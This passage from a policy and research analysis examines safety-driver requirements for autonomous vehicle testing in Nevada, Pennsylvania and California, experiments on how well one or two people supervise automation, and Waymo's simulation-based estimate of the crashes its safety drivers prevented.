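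Hours in bad weather are harder to schedule. If it rains or snows during a fifth of her time on the road, she has only 20 of those hours after those five weeks. At four hours a week, the last ten take another two and a half weeks. She meets the experience requirement after twelve and a half weeks, with 250 hours in the car.

A company that tested only in daylight and dry weather could qualify her in ten weeks, because neither the night nor the weather requirement would apply. If she drove alone for two of those weeks, those 40 hours would not count and she would finish two weeks later. A driving offence 18 months before she applied could delay her much longer than any shortage of hours, because she would have to wait another 18 months for a clean record.

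Requiring 200 hours is a sensible way to test whether a safety driver is familiar with the car. By then she should know how it handles an unprotected left turn or a badly marked lane, and she will have had a colleague beside her while she learned. The hours are a weaker test of whether she will stay vigilant when she works alone, because every driver who qualifies has earned them with a colleague in the car. The driver in Tempe had worked at Uber for about four months before she began testing alone, so she might well have had 200 hours with a partner by then.

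The attentiveness measure is therefore the most important condition, provided that the company keeps using it after the person starts working alone. One good score at the end of training is weak evidence that the person will still be attentive after many uneventful shifts.

### Nevada's earlier rule

Nevada required two people in a test vehicle more than eight years before Pennsylvania made that the default. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) applied to every test on a public highway, at any speed. One person had to sit where they could take complete control of the steering, throttle and brakes. Both had to hold a driving licence, be trained to operate the vehicle, and know its capabilities and limitations. A company could use fewer people only with the department's advance approval.

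| | Nevada, 2012 | Pennsylvania, 2018 | Pennsylvania, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary beyond the first person | Voluntary beyond the first person |
| Where two people were the default | All public highways | Roads posted above 25 mph | All roads |
| Second person's seat | Not specified | Front passenger seat, if there was one | Another seat allowed if communication did not suffer |
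| How a company could use one person | Approval in advance | Enhanced training plan | Audited plan, 200 hours and other conditions |

The two states differed more in what the second person had to do. Nevada required both people to "actively monitor for any aberration" in how the vehicle worked, so an engineer absorbed in a laptop would have been breaking the rule. Pennsylvania's looser 2018 wording was a more accurate description of what test crews did, because somebody has to take notes. Nevada's wording offered more protection if companies followed it, but a police officer watching a test car go by would have had trouble telling whether they did.

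The same Nevada regulation required two people in vehicles still being tested, but allowed a vehicle with a certificate of compliance to run with nobody inside if the certificate covered that use. Nevada thus based the size of the crew on the maturity of the technology, while Pennsylvania in 2018 based it on the road. Nevada's approach seems more logical for a rule about catching software failures, because an immature system can fail on any road, but it requires someone to be able to judge when the system is mature.

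In a statement attached to the regulation, the department wrote that it lacked the expertise to create technical standards for safety testing. It relied instead on conditions it could check, such as 10,000 miles of earlier automated driving and a bond or cash deposit of $1 million to $3 million, depending on the number of vehicles.

The statement doesn't explain why two people were necessary. Google, carmakers' associations and insurers commented on the draft. The department recorded disputes over data recorders, liability and the definition of an autonomous vehicle, but none over crew size. Crew size may have been uncontroversial because companies were already using two people.

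Nevada's two-person rule appears to have been *Section 482A.130* of the Nevada Administrative Code, which the state amended in 2016 and repealed on 8 March 2019. Under Nevada Revised Statutes' *Testing or operation of autonomous vehicle* (2021), a test vehicle needs one human operator who can take immediate manual control, and a fully autonomous vehicle needs none. Pennsylvania adopted two people as its general default about eighteen months after Nevada repealed its rule.

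### Act 130 and driverless operation

By the time Pennsylvania's legislators took up the subject, the argument had moved from whether an autonomous vehicle needed a second person to whether it needed a driver at all. In March 2022 the House Transportation Committee held a hearing on the bill that became Act 130 (*Presentation on HB 2398 (Oberlander) Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2022). Kathryn Marshall, counsel for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, wanted companies to be able to operate "with or without a human driver", as 18 other states already allowed, and warned that Pennsylvania would otherwise fall behind.

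Kelley Yemen, speaking for the City of Philadelphia, objected that the bill no longer required a driver on board or in a remote location, as an earlier draft had. She wanted that requirement restored while the technology was still developing. John Mataya of the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, wanted a human safety operator in the vehicle even if it had no steering wheel or pedals.

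The committee also heard two contradictory accounts of the safety record. Marshall called it "remarkable" after a dozen years of testing on public roads, while Noah Karn of the state's Insurance Federation cited 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving vehicles, against 4.1 for conventional ones. Neither account could settle whether to remove the driver, because most of the record came from vehicles with safety drivers on board and reflected the software and the person together. A good record might mean that the software was safe, or that the people were catching its mistakes.

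In November 2022, Governor Tom Wolf signed the act that the industry wanted, and most of it took effect in July 2023. Walters and Watkins (2022) summarised it for their law firm's clients in *PA Governor Signs Autonomous Vehicle Bill, Paving the Way for Commercial Deployment*: companies certify their own compliance, and those that hold a certificate may operate without a safety driver. The act also gave PennDOT the legal authority over automated vehicles that it had lacked in 2018.

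In 2020 a company needed an audited plan before it could leave one trained employee alone in a test car, but under Act 130 it could eventually leave the car empty on the basis of its own certification. This has some logic, since a company that removes the driver is asserting that the system no longer needs one, while a company with a solo safety driver still relies on a person's attention. But the consequences are much greater if that assertion is wrong.

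Where the state still refers to a driver, it uses the singular. PennDOT says that under the act, a driver is an authorised employee or contractor of a certificate holder who can monitor and control the vehicle, either from inside it or from elsewhere in the United States. The act is somewhat stricter about platoons, in which up to three trucks, buses or military vehicles travel close together under electronic coordination. Each vehicle in a platoon needs its own driver, except that one vehicle behind the leader may drive itself with nobody on board.

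PennDOT began introducing the new system in December 2023 with guidelines that covered only vehicles with a driver present. In October 2024, it updated Publication 950 to let certified companies operate with no safety driver in the driver's seat, and set conditions for remote operation. Its advisory committee had discussed the draft in March 2024. Members asked who would receive a traffic citation if an impaired remote driver caused a crash, and what a driverless vehicle should do when it blocks a road. The minutes (PennDOT, 2024) record no discussion of a second person on board.

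The current rules therefore set no general minimum crew. PennDOT's announcement of the 2024 guidelines does not mention a second person, and neither does its overview page, *Automated Vehicles*, which describes operation "with or without a human driver". The department has archived its 2018 and 2020 application forms and now uses one certificate form for all operations, including testing and carrying paying customers. A company that keeps a safety driver may still add a second person, apparently by its own choice.

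In April 2026, PennDOT's *Current Certificate Holders* named seven organisations: Aurora, Motional, Stack AV, Carnegie Mellon University, Perrone Robotics, Mapless AI and Waymo. It listed all seven as operating with a driver on board, eighteen months after PennDOT made driverless operation possible. The entries do not show how many other people were in the vehicle.

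## Experiments on watching automation, alone and in pairs

Pennsylvania asked for two people in a test car but let experienced drivers work alone. This policy makes sense only if a second person catches failures the first would miss and experience keeps a lone driver alert. Psychologists and engineers have tested related ideas, mostly with students at simulated control panels and drivers in simulators or on test tracks.

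### Why better software can be harder to supervise

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and the person supervising it as a single system. The software fails at some rate, and the person fails to deal with some share of those failures. Multiplying the two gives the rate of failures that nobody handles:

*unhandled failures per mile = software failures per mile × chance that the person misses one*

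"Missing" a failure here includes reacting too late or doing the wrong thing. The two numbers on the right are linked, because a person who has less to do becomes less reliable. As the software improves, the first number falls and the second rises. Some invented figures show what can happen:

| Software failures | Share the person misses | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 miles | 1% | 1 per 10,000 miles |
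| 1 per 1,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 5,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 50% | 1 per 20,000 miles |

From the top row to the bottom row, the software becomes a hundred times better, but the supervised car becomes only twice as safe. In the middle row, the software is ten times better than in the top row, yet the car is half as safe because the person misses twenty times as large a share of the failures. Koopman and Osyk expect road testing to be most dangerous at this middle stage, when the software fails too rarely to keep anyone alert but too often to be safe without supervision.

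On this argument, a company should tighten its supervision as the software improves, until the software is nearly good enough to drive alone. After that, the person's lapses matter little, because even if the person catches none of the software's errors, the car fails no more often than the software does.

The argument also implies that there are failures no crew can correct. Koopman and Osyk want a company to show that its safety driver is alert enough to respond in time, that the driver handles failures correctly, and that the failures are ones a person can supervise. If the car swerves towards a lorry half a second before impact, a crew of any size would have too little time to react.

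They illustrated all this with hypothetical curves, so we need experiments to find out how quickly a real person's miss rate rises.

### One person watching

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth described how vigilance breaks down during a long visual search. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite his work as a reason people are poorly suited to supervising machines. They distinguish this decline from complacency, in which people, even rested ones, learn from a reliable machine that checking it is seldom useful. The mind also tends to wander during monotonous driving, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), so a safety driver can lose track of the traffic even without using a phone.

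Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that separates the effect of automation from the difficulty of the task. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's work for a little over an hour. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, reported waypoints on a map and watched four gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events.

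Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The experimenters had warned the first group that the aid could fail, so blind trust doesn't explain the gap. These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

The students with the aid also did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly against 84 for the others. Automation can therefore improve average performance and still leave people much worse at the rare moments when they have to notice something unaided, which are the moments a safety driver is there to handle.

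Volvo researchers ran a similar test with real cars. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, a total of 76 drivers each supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag, about 60 metres and three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object.

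A driver had about a second and a half to start braking hard, as in the earlier example of a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, but could also steer around the object. Drivers had a chance to glimpse it about eight seconds earlier, from the crest of a hill.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos of the same 76 drivers. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

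| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Free to take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| High trust in the car | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Holding the wheel made no clear difference to whether drivers crashed, but trust in the car did. The researchers asked about trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced the answers. Still, almost all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Sixty of the 76 participants had received classroom training on the system's limitations, and the instructions had given objects in the lane as an example of when to step in. Presumably, drivers could know this rule and still wait for the car to brake.

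An alarm that checks the eyes and hands would have detected little wrong with most of these drivers in the final seconds, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a camera to keep safety drivers attentive. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes a more elaborate monitor that combines sensor data on the driver and the vehicle into one measure of attention, but even a perfect record of where drivers are looking doesn't show what they expect the car to do.

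A camera may be more useful earlier in the trip. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of glances that found about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. A supervisor who saw that pattern after 20 minutes could have called the driver in. The driver in Tempe had shown a similar pattern long before the crash.

Other experiments on silent failures had similar results. Pipkorn and colleagues describe one in which adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for the car ahead, failed without warning. Its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of silent lane-keeping failures in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of the lane more.

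People also come to trust an automated car quickly. *Do you trust me?* reports an experiment in which most participants supervised automation on public roads for only a couple of hours and then, correctly, let the car swerve to avoid a sudden hazard. But a safety driver who qualifies in Pennsylvania after 200 hours has had about a hundred times as long to form the habit of trusting the car.

### What a warning changes

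With a warning, drivers start responding earlier and don't have to judge whether the car is about to react. *Highly automated driving* describes a simulated Level 3 car that gave drivers a visual alert and a spoken prompt, then eight seconds to take control. The Volvo drivers had no prompt and three seconds from the moment the object reappeared. The safety driver in Tempe had responded quickly to an announced disengagement, but not to the silent failure.

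Pipkorn and colleagues expect that drivers on Volvo's test track would have responded earlier if the car had prompted them. They think drivers who trust the car let an object grow larger in the windscreen for longer because they are waiting for the car to deal with it. A prompt would end that wait, but a system that has missed a pedestrian would not give one.

People who take control in time must also steer well afterwards. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment in which people had to avoid an obstacle after a period of automatic steering. They looked further ahead than people who had been steering all along, but they drove less steadily after taking over and came closer to a collision. This is probably because steering coordinates drivers' eyes and hands, and that coordination weakens when the car steers.

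Two simulator experiments tested whether people do better if they keep some control throughout. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in a virtual-reality simulator overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car held its speed at 50 km/h and the participants could only steer. At some point in every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning.

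In half of those runs, the car steered alone until the driver turned the wheel with enough force to override it, which resembles a safety driver's situation. In the other half, the driver and the car both applied force to the wheel throughout. Drivers reacted much more slowly when the car steered alone, by 1.33 standard deviations, and came somewhat closer to hitting the motorcycle. People who reacted later tended to report having more control, so a safety driver's sense of control may be a poor guide to how well they are supervising.

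The other experiment, in *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022), was about the pedals. At the end of each run, the automation lost track of the car ahead without warning. When the automation had full control of the speed, it accelerated, and five of 24 participants crashed. When participants shared control of the pedal with it, the gap to the car ahead sometimes shrank but never came close to zero.

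Both experiments suggest that people catch failures sooner when they have something to do. A company testing a robotaxi can't make much use of this, because a safety driver who shares the steering is no longer testing whether the car can drive itself. Uber asked its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel, which looks like a compromise, but the Volvo results give little reason to think that hand position is the deciding factor.

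A better display might help without interfering with the test. Wang and colleagues put 48 drivers through six silent failures in a simulator. Some drivers saw boxes projected around every object the car had detected, some saw the car's planned path, and others saw both or neither. The boxes improved drivers' understanding of the situation most, and the analysis suggests that better understanding led to better takeovers. The planned path increased trust more, which may have drawbacks as well as benefits, given Volvo's results.

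The boxes make a silent failure slightly easier to spot, since a pedestrian without a box is one the car hasn't detected, but someone still has to notice that the box is missing. In a test car with a crew of two, the co-driver, who already monitors the system's status on a screen, could do this.

### What professional safety drivers report

The participants in these experiments were not professional safety drivers. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 people who were. These drivers had learned to steer or brake in anticipation of mistakes, to take over early, and to rely on what colleagues told them about the system's weak points.

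That is nearly the opposite of what the Volvo drivers did. Someone who has heard that the car handles a certain junction badly doesn't wait to see if it will stop. The interviews are therefore a reason to expect professionals to miss fewer failures than the public, at least failures of a familiar kind. Informal warnings from colleagues don't help with failures that nobody has seen before.

Mukherjee and colleagues cite the argument that workarounds such as early takeovers can also hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. Under Koopman and Osyk's formula, a safety driver who brakes before the software has had time to fail removes a failure from the count. The company may then overestimate its software and send the next driver out alone.

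The former Uber operators' accounts of exhaustion and boredom are less encouraging about fatigue. But interviews can't show what share of failures drivers miss, because drivers seldom find out that they missed one unless it had consequences.

### Two people watching

The usual argument for a second person is based on multiplying the two people's miss rates. If each person misses 10% of failures and their lapses are independent, both miss the same failure 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so the pair misses a tenth as many failures as one person alone.

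Two people in the same car are unlikely to miss failures independently. The same uneventful morning and the same software have lulled them both, and each knows the other is there. Suppose that sharing the job makes each person miss 20% of failures instead of 10%, and that when one misses a failure, the other misses it too 60% of the time. The pair then misses 20% × 60% = 12% of failures, slightly more than the 10% that one attentive person would miss alone. With these individual miss rates, the pair does better than one person only if each partner catches more than half of what the other misses.

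Psychologists use the term social loafing for the drop in effort when people share a task instead of doing it alone. Cymek and colleagues' explanation is that people make an effort on a shared task only as far as they expect it to affect a result they care about. One diligent person can usually do all the checking, so each partner can reasonably feel that their own checks are unnecessary. Loafing is also easier when nobody can tell who did what.

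They also cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear security. Sagan supposed that each extra person lowers everyone's individual reliability by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, and one person alone catches 90% of failures, then two or three people catch about 94%, four catch 91%, and five catch only 83%. On these figures a second person still helps, although Sagan's argument is often used to warn against adding people.

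Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that crews of two were just as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid did not announce, and just as likely to follow the aid when it was wrong. They had not recorded how often each person checked the instruments, so they couldn't tell whether the partners loafed or simply overlooked the same things. Mosier and colleagues tested aircrews in 2001 and, as Cymek and colleagues report, also saw no obvious advantage for teams.

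In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues measured how much people checked an automated process while also doing other tasks. Participants who believed a crewmate was supervising the same process checked it less than those who believed they were alone. A later experiment by Manzey and colleagues gave the same result, and the reduced checking raised the risk of missing a failure. But people working alone checked almost everything, which left no room for a pair to do better, so neither experiment could show whether two people who each check less still outperform one diligent person.

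To answer that question, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey ran a 2016 experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, did three tasks modelled on work in a chemical plant's control room. One task was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data, 144 times in 48 minutes. The system never made a mistake. Some participants worked alone and others in pairs. Partners were separated by a wall, were told not to talk, and knew that only the team's result would count.

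| Arrangement | Diagnoses left unchecked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 32 |
| One member of a pair | 59 |
| Both members of a pair combined | 19 |
| Two people each checking as often as a lone person, independently (calculated) | 7 |

Each member of a pair checked much less than a person working alone, which is strong evidence of loafing. Together, the pairs left fewer diagnoses unchecked than people working alone, 19 against 32, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person.

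That conclusion slightly overstates the results. The pairs left about 40% fewer diagnoses unchecked, and with so few pairs the experiment could easily have failed to confirm a real benefit of that size. When one partner skipped a diagnosis, the other also skipped it about a third of the time, compared with 60% in the invented example above. The pairs lost most of their potential advantage because each person tried less hard, and little, if any, of it because both overlooked the same things.

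Pairs did clearly better than individuals in the first eight minutes, but their advantage almost disappeared for most of the remaining 40 minutes. People working alone checked slightly more often over time, while members of pairs checked slightly less often. If that trend continued through a whole shift, the second person might add very little by the end.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, followed this with two more experiments in which people again checked an automated system alone or with a partner. Some of the pairs believed that only the team's performance counted. The experiments also tested whether feedback on each person's own performance would reduce loafing. The study's subtitle, "Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye", summarizes its conclusion about pairs.

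A safety driver may be prone to loafing even with nobody else on board. In a 2023 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, which Reynolds described for the British Psychological Society, 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Gizmodo reported that those who believed a competent robot had already checked the boards found fewer defects. A safety driver also shares the job with a competent machine, so on this view a colleague in the next seat is a second partner, after the car.

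### What a partner does besides watching

The Berlin experiments separated partners with a wall and forbade them to speak, unlike the pairs recommended for test cars. This isolated the effect of sharing a task, but it also removed most of what a colleague can do, such as point out a hazard, ask why the car is drifting, take the wheel when the driver is tired, or notice that the driver has gone quiet.

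There is some evidence that this happens. In an interview in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a user of a partially automated car reported not seeing an object in the road until a passenger mentioned it, and said they would otherwise have hit it. One anecdote can't show how often passengers help or distract. But in this case the passenger saw the danger while the user had the controls, a kind of catch that wasn't possible in the Berlin laboratory.

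Aviation has the longest experience with pairs monitoring automation, and people in it disagree about how much a second person helps. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union with an interest in keeping two pilots employed, holds that two rested and well-trained pilots are an airliner's most critical safety feature (Freeze, 2022, *Aviation's Safeguard*). But Cymek, quoted in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, says that two pilots who monitor the same dashboard each reduce their effort.

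Both could be right, because a second pilot can run checklists, talk to air traffic control and take over from a colleague who falls ill, even if two people read a dial no more carefully than one. In that case, the second person helps mainly by doing different tasks from the first.

In test cars, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's division of labour has the driver watch the road and the co-driver watch the screen, so neither can leave their job to the other. This should limit loafing, though it loses part of the benefit of having a second person watch the road. Nevada's old rule gave both people the same monitoring task, which is much closer to the arrangement in which students loafed.

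Loafing experiments also can't measure how well a colleague's presence deters outright neglect, as it might have in Tempe, because participants had nothing more tempting to do than their assigned tasks.

### From the laboratory to trained staff

The Volvo drivers' 28% is not a suitable miss rate for safety drivers in Koopman and Osyk's formula, because it comes from one kind of hazard, which the researchers arranged so that some people would fail. The rate for professionals could be higher or lower.

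The best reason to think it is too high is the training that safety drivers receive. Volvo's participants had heard about the system's limitations but had just spent half an hour with a car that made no mistakes. The consortium's trainees face deliberate faults on a closed course, so they know from experience what it is like when the car doesn't brake. If the main problem is a false expectation, as Victor and colleagues argue, this practice should help more than another hour in a classroom. Companies can also select people who stay alert, since attention varies greatly between people, according to *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026).

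The evidence on training is mixed. In Skitka and colleagues' study of crews, training made people less likely to follow bad instructions from the automation, but no better at noticing events it failed to announce, such as silent failures. Professional aircrews also showed no obvious benefit from teamwork in Mosier and colleagues' study, so inexperience alone may not explain the results from students.

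Failures are also much more common in experiments than on the road. The Volvo drivers had travelled no more than about 35 kilometres before something went wrong. George and colleagues' participants met a failure in every automated run, and knew that the automation might cause collisions. A safety driver on a mature system may go months without a failure. Experimental sessions are also shorter, at 48 minutes for the Berlin students, while a safety driver may supervise a car for two hours, take a break, and then do another two hours. Both differences suggest that professionals could do worse in routine work than volunteers do in experiments.

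The experiments are strong evidence that a person watching alone will miss some silent failures, even if a camera system keeps their eyes on the road. The results for pairs are less certain and apply less well to real vehicles, because the researchers deliberately stopped the partners from helping each other. A second person who has a separate job and is free to talk probably helps more than the Berlin results suggest, but this is an inference, since the experiments did not test such pairs.

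Companies already stage faults on closed courses to train safety drivers, and they could use these exercises to compare how many faults crews of one and crews of two miss. Drivers who know that a fault is coming would do better than they do on the road, but this would apply to both kinds of crew, so the comparison would still be informative.

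## Waymo: estimating the crashes that safety drivers prevented

Crashes that safety drivers prevent can't be counted directly, so Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, estimated them with counterfactual simulation. It simulated what its cars would have done if the safety drivers hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for cars around Phoenix, Arizona.

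The figures are now historical. They describe Waymo's 2019 software, running in Chrysler minivans on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph.

### How a replay works

Each replay starts just before the takeover and covers the next few seconds:

1. Waymo takes the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration at that moment and runs the driving software again on the recorded sensor data. This gives the path the car would have followed with nobody stepping in.
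2. It compares that path with the recorded movements of everyone else nearby. If the paths never overlap, it counts no contact.
3. If they do overlap, Waymo discards the other person's recorded movements and substitutes a model of how a human would have reacted. The model has a response time and limits on how hard someone can brake or swerve, and Waymo calibrated it on real collisions and near misses.
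4. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

The third step accounts for how other people react to the car. Suppose a Waymo car begins to slow for a pedestrian at the kerb, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross and drives on. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing, while the car behind follows its recorded path and drives through it. A real driver would probably have braked, so Waymo lets the simulated driver brake too.

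Waymo replayed each takeover with the software version that was in the car at the time. Later versions had learned from these same takeovers, so replaying them with newer software would have made the results look better than they were.

### What the safety drivers prevented

In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in automated mode with a safety driver. Between January 2019 and September 2020 they also drove 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

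| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More serious injury | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The totals need two adjustments to show how many contacts the safety drivers prevented. One of the 18 actual contacts involved a driverless car. Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality, after the safety driver had taken over, but Waymo listed them as simulated because the contact was somewhat worse in the simulation. Cars with a safety driver therefore had 19 real contacts and, by Waymo's estimate, would have had 46 if nobody had stepped in. On these figures, the safety drivers prevented 27 contacts, or 59% of the 46, about one every 226,000 miles.

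The safety drivers did slightly better with the most severe crashes. Of the seven contacts in these cars that were severe enough to set off an airbag, five reached that severity only in simulation.

In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the replay produced no contact, so very few takeovers prevented a crash. Contact occurred in 29 replays, which means there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Many of those would have been routine.

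Most of the real contacts were of a kind that a safety driver can do little about. In all 18, the other party ran into the Waymo car, and 14 were rear-end collisions, often while the car was waiting at a junction. Of the 29 simulated contacts, by contrast, ten involved another vehicle that failed to give way as the Waymo car drove straight on. In four more, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over each time, and in each replay the car turned into the other vehicle's path. Safety drivers can learn to expect a mistake that recurs like this.

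One event shows why the controls available to the person on board matter. Late at night, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle in the Waymo's own lane, and the safety driver took over. In the replay, the software detected the oncoming car, braked fully and stopped, but the other car then hit the Waymo at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver would not have reacted, because their driving suggested severe impairment or fatigue.

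A stop button would not have helped here, because the software had already stopped the car. The safety driver presumably steered out of the way.

### How far to trust the estimate

The count depends heavily on how the simulated people react. Waymo's model gives a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary. If the driver behind has 1.5 seconds to start braking in each of 100 replays, and the simulated driver always brakes after 1.2 seconds, the model produces no crashes. But if one real driver in ten needs longer than 1.5 seconds, about ten of those replays should have ended in a crash. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can make the count too high or too low, and suggest assigning probabilities to a range of reactions.

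The order of the steps also seems to lower the count. Waymo models other people's reactions only where the paths already overlap, so this step can remove a contact but never add one. If the car's simulated hesitation would have led another driver to pull out in front of it, the replay would not include that crash.

Waymo also judged its own safety drivers and software, using proprietary models, so outsiders can't repeat the replays. A company that wants to remove its safety drivers has an interest in finding that they prevent little, but Waymo's published estimate more than doubles the number of contacts, which makes its software look worse. The count of 27 is also small enough that chance alone could easily have made it 18 or 39, and Waymo says that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes.

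A larger problem is that 27 is a gross figure, which doesn't subtract any crashes that takeovers caused. A safety driver who brakes for a false alarm may be hit from behind, and one who swerves may hit something that the software was tracking. Schwall and colleagues include real contacts that followed a takeover, but they don't say whether the takeover caused any of them.

Even so, this is better evidence about professionals than the experiments on students and ordinary drivers. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them continually for drowsiness. If they had missed silent failures as often as the Volvo drivers did, some of the 18 real contacts should have involved the Waymo car driving into something, but none did. The study does not give the miss rate that Koopman and Osyk's formula requires, because it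 would not include failures that nobody noticed and that did no harm.

### Crashes that followed a takeover

Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California have had to report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) since 2014. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviewed the 233 reports filed before January 2020.

| What was driving before the collision | Reports |
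|---|---|
| Automated driving system until impact | 127 |
| Automated driving system, then a person | 41 |
| Apparently a person throughout | 65 |

In 19 of the 41 crashes that followed a disengagement, the safety driver had taken over as a precaution. In 16, someone nearby was behaving recklessly. Three disengagements followed an unwanted movement by the car, two were part of a planned test, and one was an operator error. The researchers attributed none to a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software, although an "unwanted movement" seems similar to one. In about 28 of the 41, the collision was the next event after the disengagement.

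When a safety driver takes over just before a crash, they may have acted correctly but too late, or reduced the force of an unavoidable crash. The takeover may also have made no difference, for example if another car was already about to hit the vehicle from behind. Or the safety driver may have caused the crash by braking or steering unexpectedly. The figure of one operator error in 41 is reassuring, but it comes from reports written by the companies that employed the operators.

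The 65 crashes in manual driving show that a trained employee with full control still has accidents. They are weak evidence of how well that employee supervises the automated system, and calculating a crash rate would require the number of miles driven manually.

California's crash rate is another reason not to apply the Phoenix estimate elsewhere. Song and colleagues calculated that Waymo's test cars had 15 crashes per million miles in California between 2015 and 2019. Around Phoenix in 2019, its cars with a safety driver on board had about three contacts per million miles, even though Waymo counted the most trivial touches. Busier streets and older software probably both contributed to California's higher rate, and either could also change how often a safety driver has a crash to prevent.

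### Why disengagement reports don't count prevented crashes

California also required companies to report their disengagements every year. In the Phoenix area, counting every takeover as a prevented contact would have overstated the number prevented at least a thousandfold.

California's definition of a reportable disengagement was also unclear, so two companies with identical cars could have filed very different numbers. Waymo's 2020 study described it as covering only certain disengagements relevant to safety. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules adopted in 2026, described the old requirement as covering any switch out of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones.

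Some disengagements were also missing from the companies' reports, so Song and colleagues could not match all 41 crashes to a reported disengagement. The DMV had not set standard categories for causes, so the researchers devised their own from each company's wording.

The most serious flaw is that a worse safety driver makes the report look better. A driver who misses a failure that the system doesn't flag won't take over, and if the failure has no consequences, there is nothing to report. A company that told its drivers to step in early would have looked less advanced than one that let them wait.

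Earlier reports included a reaction time, which averaged 0.83 to 0.87 seconds according to Song and colleagues' review. This was the time from an alert to manual control, so it doesn't apply to failures that trigger no alert.

### How California changed the rules

The California DMV published a draft of new rules for comment in April 2025. In December, it released a revised text that proposed dropping disengagement reports. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* said it supported "replacing disengagement reporting" with something more closely related to safety. After another round of comments in January and February 2026, the state approved the rules on 28 April, the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department finally concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide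 meaningful safety insights".

Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies instead report each takeover that responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Each monthly report gives the time, the location and a cause from a set list, described in plain language. Companies must also report their test mileage and hard braking by the software. These duties began in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect.

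Companies have to report such a takeover even if their simulations predict that no crash would have happened. The rule therefore doesn't rely on the models that Waymo's estimate depended on, but it also means that the new reports, like the old ones, are not a count of prevented crashes.

The reports may even miss some of the most valuable takeovers. If the safety driver in Tempe had braked in time, Uber could have pointed out that its system had detected no fault and called the takeover precautionary. The DMV could disagree, because the definition includes degraded performance. Whether the reports include failures that the system doesn't detect will depend on how companies interpret that definition.

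### Waymo's specialists today

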